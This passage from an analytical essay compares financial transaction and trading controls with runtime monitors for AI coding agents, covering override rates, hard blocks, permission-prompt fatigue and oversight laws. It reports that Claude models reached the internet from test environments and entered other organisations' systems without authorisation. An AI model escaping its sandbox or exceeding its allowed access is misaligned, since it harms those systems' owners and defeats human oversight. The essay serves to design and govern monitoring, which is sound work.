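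Those tests checked whether the fixes were still necessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures and ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without it. The model completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the original failure did not occur even without the fix. Only one of those three actually tested whether a rule had become unnecessary, because in another a written version of the same rule was still in place, and in the third the agent never tried the command that the guard was meant to stop.

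This is one person's system, and most of the rules gave the agent instructions rather than blocking its actions. Only 6 of the 118 failures were destructive or risky actions. Three clean runs may be enough to drop a rule about punctuation, but they are far too few to justify removing a guard against a rare disaster, since they are compatible with a failure rate above 50%.

Still, testing old rules can be cheap. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule.

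An outdated rule can also make users more permissive. Its false blocks may lead a developer to switch off the whole guard, including rules the team still needs.

### Signs a team can track

The override rate is the share of blocks that users reverse, by approving the action or by running it outside the monitor. An increase could mean that the monitor is making more false blocks or that users are paying less attention. To find out which, the team can review a sample of overrides, as the hospital studies did. If 45 of 50 overrides were justified, the monitor needs fixing, but if only 15 were, users are probably overriding it out of habit.

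A team can learn little from the approval rate for permission prompts, so it should also measure how often people catch dangerous requests. It could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally show a dangerous-looking command that does nothing if approved. If developers refused 7 of 50 such prompts, the catch rate would be 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%, which is precise enough to show that the prompts offer little protection. Response time is easier to measure and also useful, because nobody can assess a long command in half a second.

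Counting allow rules is useful only if the team also records how much each one permits. One rule that allows every Python program can permit more than 100 rules for specific commands. The team should track the share of actions that skip review. If new rules raise that share from 20% to 60%, the number of prompts falls by half, and a manager who sees only the prompts might think the agent has become safer. The team should also track the share of sessions that start with checks off, split by whether they run in a sandbox.

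Finally, the team can count exceptions that have no owner, reason or expiry date. A team that adds four exceptions a month and never removes any will have 48 after a year. If each expires after 90 days, it will have about 12, plus any renewals. The team should track renewals too, because people can approve those as automatically as they approve prompts.

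## Systems that block payments and trades in real time

Unlike most money-laundering monitoring, some financial controls have to stop a payment or trade before it goes through. There is often no time for an analyst to review it, so someone has to decide in advance which errors to accept and who bears the resulting losses.

### Block's 10% threshold

The US company Block runs Cash App, a payments app that also lets people send bitcoin. Block used information from two vendors to check whether the wallets receiving bitcoin had links to terrorism. A wallet's "exposure" is roughly the share of its funds that tracing software connects to terrorism. In April 2025, the New York State Department of Financial Services found that, when Block used one vendor's information, its system raised no alert until a wallet's exposure passed 1% and did not automatically block a transaction until exposure passed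 10%.

If $90,000 of the $1 million that had passed through a wallet came from terrorism-linked sources, an exposure of 9%, Block's system would have raised an alert but let the payment go ahead. If only $9,000 came from those sources, it would not have raised an alert. The alerts offered little protection, because Block had a backlog of more than 169,000 by 2020. In a later period that the department reviewed, Block took an average of 70 days to start investigating an alert.

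The department noted that sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal, but it did not rule out every threshold above zero. It faulted Block for going above 0% "without a risk-based analysis supporting that decision". Such an analysis might sometimes justify a higher threshold, because bitcoin passes through many hands and tracing software makes mistakes, so a shopkeeper's wallet could show slight exposure for innocent reasons. But Block would have needed evidence, such as a review of wallets just below each threshold. Block paid a $40 million penalty, which also covered many other failures, so the cost of the thresholds alone is unknown.

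An agent monitor could use the same default for a narrow class of actions, such as sending a password to an unfamiliar server or changing the monitor's own settings. It would block all of them unless someone could justify an exception. If 1 in 10,000 harmless actions falls into the class, this adds at most 100 false blocks per million actions, compared with about 4,000 at auto mode's published rate. Blocking a broad class, such as all uploads, would add far more false blocks.

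### Screening customers instead of payments

An instant payment in the EU has to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, which is too little time for an analyst to check a possible sanctions match. Banks used to screen the payer and recipient of each payment against sanctions lists. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the large majority of flagged payments did not involve anyone on the lists, but banks rejected them because there was no time to check.

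The regulation gives no figure for these wrongly rejected payments, but it changes when banks do the check. Since January 2025, providers of instant payments have had to screen their own customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen, at least once a day and immediately after any change to the lists. During an instant payment, neither bank may screen the payer or recipient against those lists again. Banks can still stop a payment under money-laundering law or other kinds of sanctions.

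This works because the sanctions apply to the account holder, whose identity doesn't change from one payment to the next. Suppose a customer shares a name with someone on the list and makes 20 instant payments a month. If each payment triggers a match, the old method could reject all 20. With daily screening, an analyst can investigate the match once and record that the customer is a different person, and the payments go through.

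The new method gives up some protection because the payer's bank now has to rely on the recipient's bank to screen its own customers. One careless bank can let sanctioned people receive money from customers of every other bank. The regulation therefore requires the maximum fine for a company that fails to do the daily check to be at least 10% of its annual turnover.

Some of an agent monitor's checks could also happen before the agent needs an answer. A company could review the servers, code packages and outside tools its agents use, and keep a list of approved ones. When an agent uploads a file, the monitor would only have to look up the destination on the list. The company would need to repeat the review whenever a package or tool changed, just as banks repeat theirs when the sanctions lists change. But the review can't determine whether an agent should upload a particular file, such as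 a customer's medical records, to an approved server, because that depends on what the user asked for.

The regulation also requires banks to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. If the two don't match, the bank warns the payer that the money may go to someone else. If they almost match, it shows the name on the account. The payer can go ahead in either case.

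A bank that does this check properly is not liable if the payer sends the money to the wrong account anyway. If the bank fails to do the check and the payment goes wrong as a result, it must refund the payer. It can then claim compensation from the recipient's bank if that bank was at fault.

The almost-match warning is a good model for permission prompts because it gives the payer a fact to compare with what they intended. When an agent asks to cancel a job by number, the prompt could likewise show that the job belongs to a colleague. The liability rule is a riskier model. If a vendor could avoid responsibility by showing a warning, it would have a reason to show too many.

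### Fewer checks for providers with less fraud

EU rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning payers must prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. This stops some fraud but also interrupts honest customers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers with low enough fraud rates skip the extra step for some low-risk payments.

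The exemption, as given in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Transaction risk analysis*, applies only if the provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a set limit, the payment is under a maximum amount, and the provider's real-time analysis finds nothing abnormal. For card payments of up to €250, the fraud limit is 6 basis points, or €6 in every €10,000, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. The limit is lower for larger payments.

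*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. The rate includes payments that skipped the extra authentication step and those that went through it, and it counts fraud even if the provider later recovers the money. Auditors check the figures. The European Banking Authority confirms that each provider qualifies on its own rate, so a bank with a low rate can use the exemption even if the other provider in the transaction has a higher one.

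The rule gives providers a reason to reduce fraud, since a lower fraud rate means fewer interruptions for their customers. However, the fraud rate does not count legitimate payments that the provider declines. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of payments in a quarter, of which €80,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 8 basis points, which is too high to qualify. It then starts declining the riskiest €2 million of payments, which includes €25,000 of the fraud. Its rate falls to 5.6 basis points and it qualifies, although almost 99% of the money in the declined payments was legitimate.

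The instant payments law partly fills this gap for sanctions screening. Banks must report each year what share of payments they rejected because of sanctions, and the European Commission must assess by October 2028 whether the daily screening has prevented unnecessary obstacles to instant payments. A rejection rate doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes, but a sharp rise would at least prompt someone to check.

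A company could apply the same idea to agents by requiring approval for fewer low-risk actions while a team's measured rate of harm stays under a limit. It should also measure false blocks, or a team could qualify by blocking almost everything. The harder problem is that harmful actions may be too rare for a reliable measurement. Suppose the limit is 1 harmful action in 20,000, and a team's agents take 5,000 actions a quarter. A team with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, four times the limit, would still have no harmful actions in about 37% of quarters and would qualify by luck.

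Payment providers have far more data, and their customers usually report missing money, whereas an agent's user may never notice a leaked file. The approach would therefore suit a vendor or a very large company better than a single team, but even they would have to look for unreported harm.

### Order limits that were too high to work

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that automatically reject orders to stock exchanges if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer sends the orders. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

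The rule covers totals as well as single orders. Its credit and capital limits apply to each customer's combined orders, and its price and size checks can cover orders placed over a short period. Agent monitors also need limits on totals, because an agent allowed to delete ten files at a time can delete 10,000 in 1,000 steps.

The rule doesn't specify how high the limits should be. Guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, leaves credit and capital limits to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a summary on Mondaq. As Merrill Lynch's limits show, a firm can have every required control and still get almost no protection.

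In 2016, Merrill agreed to pay a $12.5 million penalty after its orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), one limit allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so an order could equal 63 days of normal trading without being blocked. Some limits were as high as 25 million shares. Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began.

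*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary on the law blog SEC Actions, describes an order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys that Merrill sent with the wrong trading algorithm. The price fell more than 99% in under two seconds. The order was less than a tenth of the lowest size limit that applied to most of Merrill's institutional orders, so the limit did not block it. In another case, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a trader sent the whole order to be executed immediately, and the price rose 4%.

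A 50,000-share limit would have stopped both orders. But the Tyco order was the right size, and the trader's mistake was sending it too fast. A limit on shares sent at once would have caught that mistake without blocking the order the customer wanted. An agent monitor could similarly distinguish between permanently deleting 1,000 files and moving them to a folder from which the user can restore them.

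Senior managers of the trading businesses chose many of the limits, and those businesses would have borne the cost of any false blocks. Merrill's periodic reviews confirmed only that the controls worked as designed and did not examine whether the limits were low enough. A limit that almost no order can reach will easily pass such a review and have a false positive rate close to zero. A better review would test the control on both past mistakes and ordinary orders and count how many of each it stopped.

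Other investors bore some of the harm. A spokesman for Bank of America, Merrill's parent company, said it knew of no client who had been harmed, since exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances, according to American Banker's *B of A Fined by SEC on Risk Controls at Merrill Unit*. The statement did not cover people who were not clients, such as anyone whose sale of Qualys shares during those two seconds was not cancelled. The exchanges imposed a further $3 million fine.

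### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the quantity instead of the value, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, the trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because a data feed was unavailable, the system multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

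A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders could not override. The trader overrode the other 646 with one click. A final confirmation box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

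The table shows which controls stopped the orders.

| Control | Orders stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Warnings the trader could override | 0 | $0 |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| None (still active until the trader cancelled) | 42 | $24.6 billion |

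The controls that the trader couldn't override stopped or suspended about 94% of the $444 billion. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. An index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

The most useful warning was about the basket's total value, but it didn't show the total because the market data was missing. A hard block on any basket whose total the system couldn't calculate would have stopped the trade. Auto mode does something similar when its classifier returns no verdict. But with this approach, every data failure also blocks legitimate work.

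Traders had also learned to expect the pop-up. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk explained that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, internal auditors reported that managers of a related business did not monitor how traders overrode warnings in several systems, including the one involved in 2022. Citigroup could have counted the overrides to find which warnings traders always dismissed.

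Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block that stopped any basket above a total value, which was $4 billion by 2022. The block would have prevented the incident, but Citigroup did not add it in London until 11 days afterward. The basket the trader intended was about a seventieth of the limit, and the mistaken one was 111 times the limit. When the gap is that wide, a limit can stop an error like this with little risk of stopping ordinary trades.

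Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the mistaken orders.

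In a separate system for quoting prices to clients, traders changed a limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still finds firms with no procedures to ensure that temporary limit changes expire, according to its *Market Access Rule*. An agent monitor could avoid this problem by automatically reverting every temporary change to its settings on a set date.

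The staff who should have caught the error in real time did not catch it before the trader did. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. An AI agent can also do most of its damage within minutes, so a person may respond to an alert too late.

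### When to use a hard block

A false hard block costs more than a false warning because the user can't simply dismiss it. But a warning prevents harm only if the user heeds it. Suppose dismissing a warning costs $2, getting an administrator to lift a hard block costs $100, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers. With p as the chance of harm and M as the cost of a miss, as before, the expected savings are:

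warning: 0.136pM − 2(1 − p)

hard block: pM − 100(1 − p)

The best choice is whichever saves more, or neither if both would lose money.

| Cost of a missed harmful action | Allow the action | Show a warning | Use a hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Below 0.15% | 0.15% to 1.1% | Above 1.1% |
| $1 million | Below 0.0015% | 0.0015% to 0.011% | Above 0.011% |

If users heeded every warning about a harmful action, a warning would always be better than a hard block, because it would prevent the same harm while disrupting legitimate actions less. The case for hard blocks therefore depends on how often users ignore these warnings. A company can measure this with planted requests before deciding which actions need a hard block.

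A hard block also has to stay in force even when it annoys someone. A developer who leaves auto mode to get past one of Anthropic's hard denies may forget to turn auto mode back on. The market access rule avoids this problem by giving the broker, not the customer, control of the limits. A company could likewise keep its hard blocks in central settings that developers can't change, and let an administrator approve a single action without switching off the other blocks.

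## What regulators require of monitoring programmes

US bank regulators require a bank to base its alert thresholds on its risks, test them, record its reasons for choosing them and make someone answerable for the result. They don't set a maximum share of false alerts or missed laundering. There are far fewer requirements for agent monitors, and most of those are voluntary or won't apply until late 2027.

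### New York's Part 504

Part 504 of New York's banking regulations took effect on 1 January 2017. It covers state-licensed banks, New York branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters. *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (Fisch and Boucher) describes it as the first rule of its kind. The state's Department of Financial Services wrote it after several investigations found weak monitoring, which the department blamed on a lack of "robust governance, oversight, and accountability at senior levels".

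Under the text in New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, an institution that monitors transactions for laundering must:

- base its detection scenarios on an assessment of its own risks, with thresholds designed to detect possible laundering;
- test the whole system before and after launch, including the data going in, the logic of the scenarios and the alerts coming out;
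- keep "easily understandable" documents that set out its scenarios, assumptions and thresholds;
- keep checking whether those scenarios, assumptions and thresholds are still relevant;
- control, report and audit any changes to the programme.

For the filter that flags $30,000 in cash over 15 days, the bank would have to write down the assumptions behind both numbers. If it later lowered the amount to $25,000, its change procedures should leave a record that an auditor could check. The continuing review should also catch temporary settings that are no longer needed, like the 15% price limit that Citigroup left in place for more than two years.

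The rule covers data as well as thresholds. An institution must identify every source of relevant data and check that the data reaches the monitoring system complete and accurate. TD Bank's main problem was that its monitoring system never received some payments, so no threshold could have flagged them.

Part 504 treats sanctions screening separately because the institution has to stop a prohibited payment before it goes through. The draft rule would also have applied this real-time filter to internal watch lists and lists of politically exposed persons, people in prominent public positions whom banks watch for signs of corruption. Most payments to such people are legal, so blocking every match would have stopped many legitimate payments. The final rule requires the filter only for the sanctions lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, part of the US Treasury.

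The department also changed the standard for the filter. The draft required technology "adequate to capture" prohibited transactions, which could be read as allowing no misses. The final version requires a system "reasonably designed to identify" them, so a single miss doesn't by itself show that the system breaks this rule.

By 15 April each year, the board of directors or one or more senior officers must sign a statement confirming that they have reviewed the necessary documents, have taken all necessary steps to check that the programme complies, and believe that it does. The institution must keep the supporting records for five years.

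The draft rule required the chief compliance officer alone to sign the certificate, with possible criminal penalties if it was false or incorrect. The final rule allows the board to sign instead and no longer mentions criminal penalties for the signatory. I think the board is the better choice, because a compliance officer often can't set the budget. At U.S. Bank, the anti-money-laundering officer warned that there were too few staff for the work, but the bank kept the caps. But when every director signs, there may be no one who feels personally responsible.

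Part 504 sets no error rate, and it doesn't explicitly require below-threshold testing, so a bank could test its system's output by reviewing only the alerts.

### The staffing clause that New York dropped

The December 2015 draft went further and barred programme changes made because an institution "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts". It also barred changes intended to avoid or minimise the filing of suspicious activity reports (SARs).

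Banks objected that the clause would also forbid them from removing false alarms, since the usual reason for removing them is to save reviewers' time. In the earlier cash-deposit example, raising the threshold for cash businesses to $40,000 was worthwhile because it saved 900 reviews and lost only about four reports. Under the draft, a bank with plenty of analysts could probably have made this change, but a bank short of analysts might have broken the rule by making it. A strict examiner could have accused either bank of trying to file fewer reports.

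The clause did have the advantage of describing what U.S. Bank had done. A regulator with the bank's memos could easily have proved that the bank had set its alert caps to suit its staffing.

The clause was weak because it tested the bank's motive instead of its evidence. A rule could instead have allowed any change that the bank supported with a sample of the cases it would stop reviewing. That rule would have allowed the change for cash businesses, because only 0.4% of those cases led to a report, but not U.S. Bank's caps, because about half of the sampled cases just below the caps led to one.

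The department replaced the ban with a duty to keep records. An institution that identifies something needing material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and make those documents available to the department. The duty applies only to problems the institution has identified, which gives it a reason not to look for them. If a New York institution stopped testing below its caps once the results became embarrassing, as the federally supervised U.S. Bank did, it would have fewer problems to document.

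Although New York's final rule dropped the ban, setting thresholds by headcount is still unacceptable. The rule requires enough funding for a compliant programme, qualified people to review the alerts, and thresholds designed to detect laundering. The FFIEC's instructions to federal examiners also warn against fitting the number of alerts to existing staff. But a New York examiner now has to show that the threshold was badly designed or the programme underfunded, which takes more work than pointing to why the bank changed the threshold.

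### Independent testing and adequate resources

Federal rules cover thresholds in less detail. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a 1992 law allowed the Treasury to set minimum standards for banks' programmes, and a 2001 law made such programmes mandatory. The four "pillars" of the standards are internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, continuing staff training, and independent testing. Regulators later added customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is and what activity to expect from them.

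Independent testing means someone other than the people who run the programme must check it. U.S. Bank's software manager, who wrote the system's validations, would not qualify. The requirement covers the whole programme and doesn't prescribe how to test a threshold. An auditor can usefully confirm that analysts closed their alerts on time and kept good notes without finding out what the system missed.

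None of the four pillars specifies how much a bank must spend on its programme. When banks have under-resourced their programmes, regulators have mainly penalised the results, as they did at U.S. Bank and TD Bank. In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress added that banks should direct more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers and activities than towards lower-risk ones, but it did not specify how much they should spend overall.

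The same law requires the Treasury to take into account that banks are "spending private compliance funds for a public and private benefit". This gives the Treasury a reason to avoid imposing unnecessary costs.

### New guidance on models, with gaps at both ends

The OCC issued its April 2026 guidance on model risk jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on applying model risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems, so no separate statement now covers those systems.

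The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Although it isn't enforceable, regulators can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Much of the advice would suit an agent monitor. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, compare its output with what actually happened, and watch for changes in customers or products that make it less accurate. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validating it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or data behind it.

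The guidance covers a machine-learning system that ranks alerts, like the one tested at DNB. It probably doesn't cover the $30,000 deposit filter, because it excludes simple fixed rules, though this is less clear if the bank derived the $30,000 from a statistical analysis of its customers. The guidance doesn't solve the problem that a bank rarely learns whether a closed alert involved laundering.

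A monitor built on a language model, such as auto mode's classifier, would probably fall under the exclusion for generative AI. A bank whose programmers use coding agents would therefore have to rely on its general risk management to decide how to test the monitor. In April, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. That request may lead to more specific guidance.

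### Proposals to concentrate on higher risks

FinCEN proposed a broad reform of anti-money-laundering programmes on 7 April 2026, and three other federal agencies proposed matching rules for the institutions they supervise. The Federal Reserve separately published a similar proposal on 7 July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both as proposals on 26 October. FinCEN's changes would take effect 12 months after the final rule, so banks are unlikely to have to comply before late 2027.

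Two changes in FinCEN's proposal matter for thresholds. The first would turn the 2020 law's principle on resources into a regulation and explicitly allow banks to spend less on lower-risk customers and activities. The second would limit when regulators can punish a bank for carrying out its programme badly.

Banks had asked for the first change. FinCEN's earlier proposal, issued in 2024 and now withdrawn, would have required a bank to match its resources to its risk profile, taking both higher and lower risks into account. None of the commenters supported this wording, and they feared that examiners could still penalise a bank for moving staff away from low-risk work.

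A bank could find more laundering at no extra cost by moving reviews to a better rule. In the earlier example based on U.S. Bank, moving 1,000 reviews added about 480 reports. But a bank that fears criticism for every report it loses may not reassign its analysts.

But a bank has to know which customers are low risk, and much of its evidence comes from past alerts. A group can look safe because the bank has never examined it. A random sample would help the bank find out. Suppose a bank wants to stop reviewing a group of 50,000 customers, and its analysts check 300 of them at random and find nothing to report. By the rule of three, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group are reportable. That is below the 2.5% at which reviews broke even in the cash-deposit example, so the bank could reasonably move its analysts elsewhere. The sample would cost $15,000 at $50 a review.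 FinCEN would require a documented risk assessment, but the assessment would not have to include such a sample.

The second change treats failures to establish a programme differently from failures to implement it. A bank establishes a programme by designing suitable policies and controls, including its risk assessments, testing, training and choice of compliance officer. It must then implement that programme "in all material respects". Regulators could still act on any failure to establish a programme. If a bank had properly established one, they could take enforcement or other major action only over "significant or systemic" failures to implement it, not over isolated, technical or immaterial ones.

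McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives examples of failures that would count, such as processes that leave higher risks poorly covered and data problems that seriously weaken a bank's controls. On that description, TD Bank's failure to monitor 92% of its transaction volume would still qualify, but one outdated threshold in an otherwise sound programme probably would not.

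U.S. Bank's alert caps would be vulnerable for a different reason. The bank had test results that showed what the caps were missing, but left them in place. FinCEN gives a similar example of a bank that keeps treating a type of customer as low risk after its tests show that the risk is high. Such a programme is not "reasonably designed", so the bank has failed to establish a programme, and the higher bar for enforcement doesn't apply.

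A bank that never sampled below its thresholds might be better placed than one that did. FinCEN tries to prevent this by telling examiners to ask whether a bank "knows or should know" of resource problems that could stop it from implementing its programme. How well this works will depend on what examiners think a bank should have known. If they expected every large bank to sample below its thresholds, a large bank would gain nothing by avoiding the tests.

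### Arguments over the proposals

The Treasury argues that supervisors have rewarded paperwork over results. The Treasury Secretary has criticised a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and FinCEN expects the change to give law enforcement more useful information about the most serious threats. FinCEN also argues that banks understand their customers better than the government does, so they should have more discretion over how they use their staff. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, made a similar argument in November in support of a separate FinCEN proposal on customer due diligence, saying that giving banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats would make those checks more effective (FDIC, 2026).

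FinCEN also hopes to reduce the harm that monitoring does to innocent customers. It wants banks to base account closures on real risks and the facts of each case, rather than on outside pressure or suspicion of whole categories of customer. This is one of the few places where US rules address the burden of false positives on customers as well as on banks. But a better closure policy wouldn't reduce the number of false alerts, and the proposal sets no limit on closures or false alerts.

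Law firms doubt that FinCEN's proposed rule would change much. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that it brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". If so, the proposal would mostly codify existing practice. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) adds that regulators already expect programmes to be based on risk, that the proposal doesn't define "in all material respects", and that the line between establishing and implementing a programme is unclear. Banking agencies also have powers outside the Bank Secrecy Act, so the proposed limits on enforcement might protect banks less than they seem to.

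When a threshold is too high, the bank's exposure to regulatory action depends heavily on whether the fault lies in the programme's design or in how staff ran it. An examiner could call the threshold a design flaw, which would leave the bank fully exposed to regulatory action. The bank could reply that the design was sound and that its staff had set one number badly, so only a significant or systemic failure would justify action.

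I find the argument for moving resources stronger than the argument for a higher enforcement bar. Moving resources would help banks stop wasting thousands of reviews on alerts that are almost always false alarms, while a higher bar could weaken their reason to look for misses. In the earlier example, a regulator that found 1 miss in 20 had to charge $190,000 for each one. If the higher bar halved the share of misses that led to a penalty, each penalty would have to double to $380,000 to keep the same incentive, and the proposal includes no such increase. However, if Subject to Inquiry is right that FinCEN already applies such a bar, the share of misses it penalises would hardly change.

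FinCEN is still imposing large penalties. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a US broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. Morrison Foerster describes the year's enforcement as focused on wilful misconduct, especially by repeat offenders.

In September, FinCEN and the banking agencies took a smaller step that may do more to resolve false alerts. Because SARs are confidential, some banks may have avoided speaking to customers about suspicious activity. The agencies' joint statement explained that a bank may discuss the underlying facts, for example by asking about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds. It didn't change the law. A market trader could then explain a run of cash deposits in one phone call, although the answer of a customer who really is laundering money is much less reliable.

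### What AI laws require of agent monitors

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties on human oversight, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk and have not yet taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

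The Act would normally class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that tidies a code repository. The Act's oversight duties therefore wouldn't cover the deletion of branches in the first example.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

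Warning reviewers about automation bias is a weak safeguard if nobody measures the effect. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and a warning might not have changed that rate much. A company could comply with Article 14 by training its reviewers and giving them a stop button, without testing whether they refuse a planted dangerous request.

The Act sets no maximum error rate for a monitor. Providers must declare how accurate a high-risk system is and test it against measures they choose themselves in advance. They must also log events and describe relevant changes to the system in their technical documentation, which could include a change of threshold. The company that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Most AI rules do less to identify a responsible person, but the people assigned may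 have no control over the threshold.

US state laws vary. California's frontier AI law, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish and justify any material change. The law defines a catastrophe as something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a wrongly deleted database would rarely qualify. It sets no error rate for runtime monitors and doesn't require developers to sample the actions their monitors allowed. It also doesn't specifically require the framework to include a monitor's threshold, though a developer that included one might have to justify loosening it.

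Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns about automation bias. The framework is voluntary, so it creates no duty to meet an error rate, record threshold changes, test for misses or name a responsible person.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers monitors more directly. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it after a series of incidents of AI models reaching systems they were not supposed to. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

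According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, including controls to stop them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
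- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

A runtime monitor could be part of the first layer, since it can block an agent's attempt to enter someone else's server. The accord would then require three sets of people to check the monitor or hear about its failures. Banks already have a similar structure, with compliance staff, independent testers and a board.

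*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI and reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

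The companies will write the standards themselves and could include a maximum miss rate, but the accord doesn't require one. Auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended". Merrill Lynch's order limits passed much the same kind of review even though they were ineffective. An agent monitor that blocks only actions scored above 99% would also operate as intended if its developer had chosen that threshold. An auditor would have to assess separately whether the threshold was sensible.

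The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". If a company breaks it, the main harm will be to its reputation. By contrast, the signed statement under Part 504 goes to a regulator that can inspect records and impose penalties. The accord also applies to developers of frontier models, not to the many companies that use their agents. A company that writes broad allow rules for its own staff would not break it.

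*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal system of industry self-regulation. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws. I think Amodei's description is more accurate, because the accord provides for people to check the controls, but no one has yet agreed on what good controls are.

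The table compares the main rules on the four points that matter most for a monitor's threshold.

| | Sets an error rate | Requires a record of threshold changes | Requires testing for misses | Makes someone responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Part 504 | No | Yes, under its controls on programme changes | Not explicitly | The board or senior officers |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | No, but providers must declare accuracy | Only if it is a relevant change to the system | Not explicitly | The provider, and trained people at the company using it |
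| California's frontier AI law | No | Only if it materially changes the published framework | Not explicitly | The developer, but no named officer |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | Not explicitly | An internal team and a board committee |

### What a limit on errors would need

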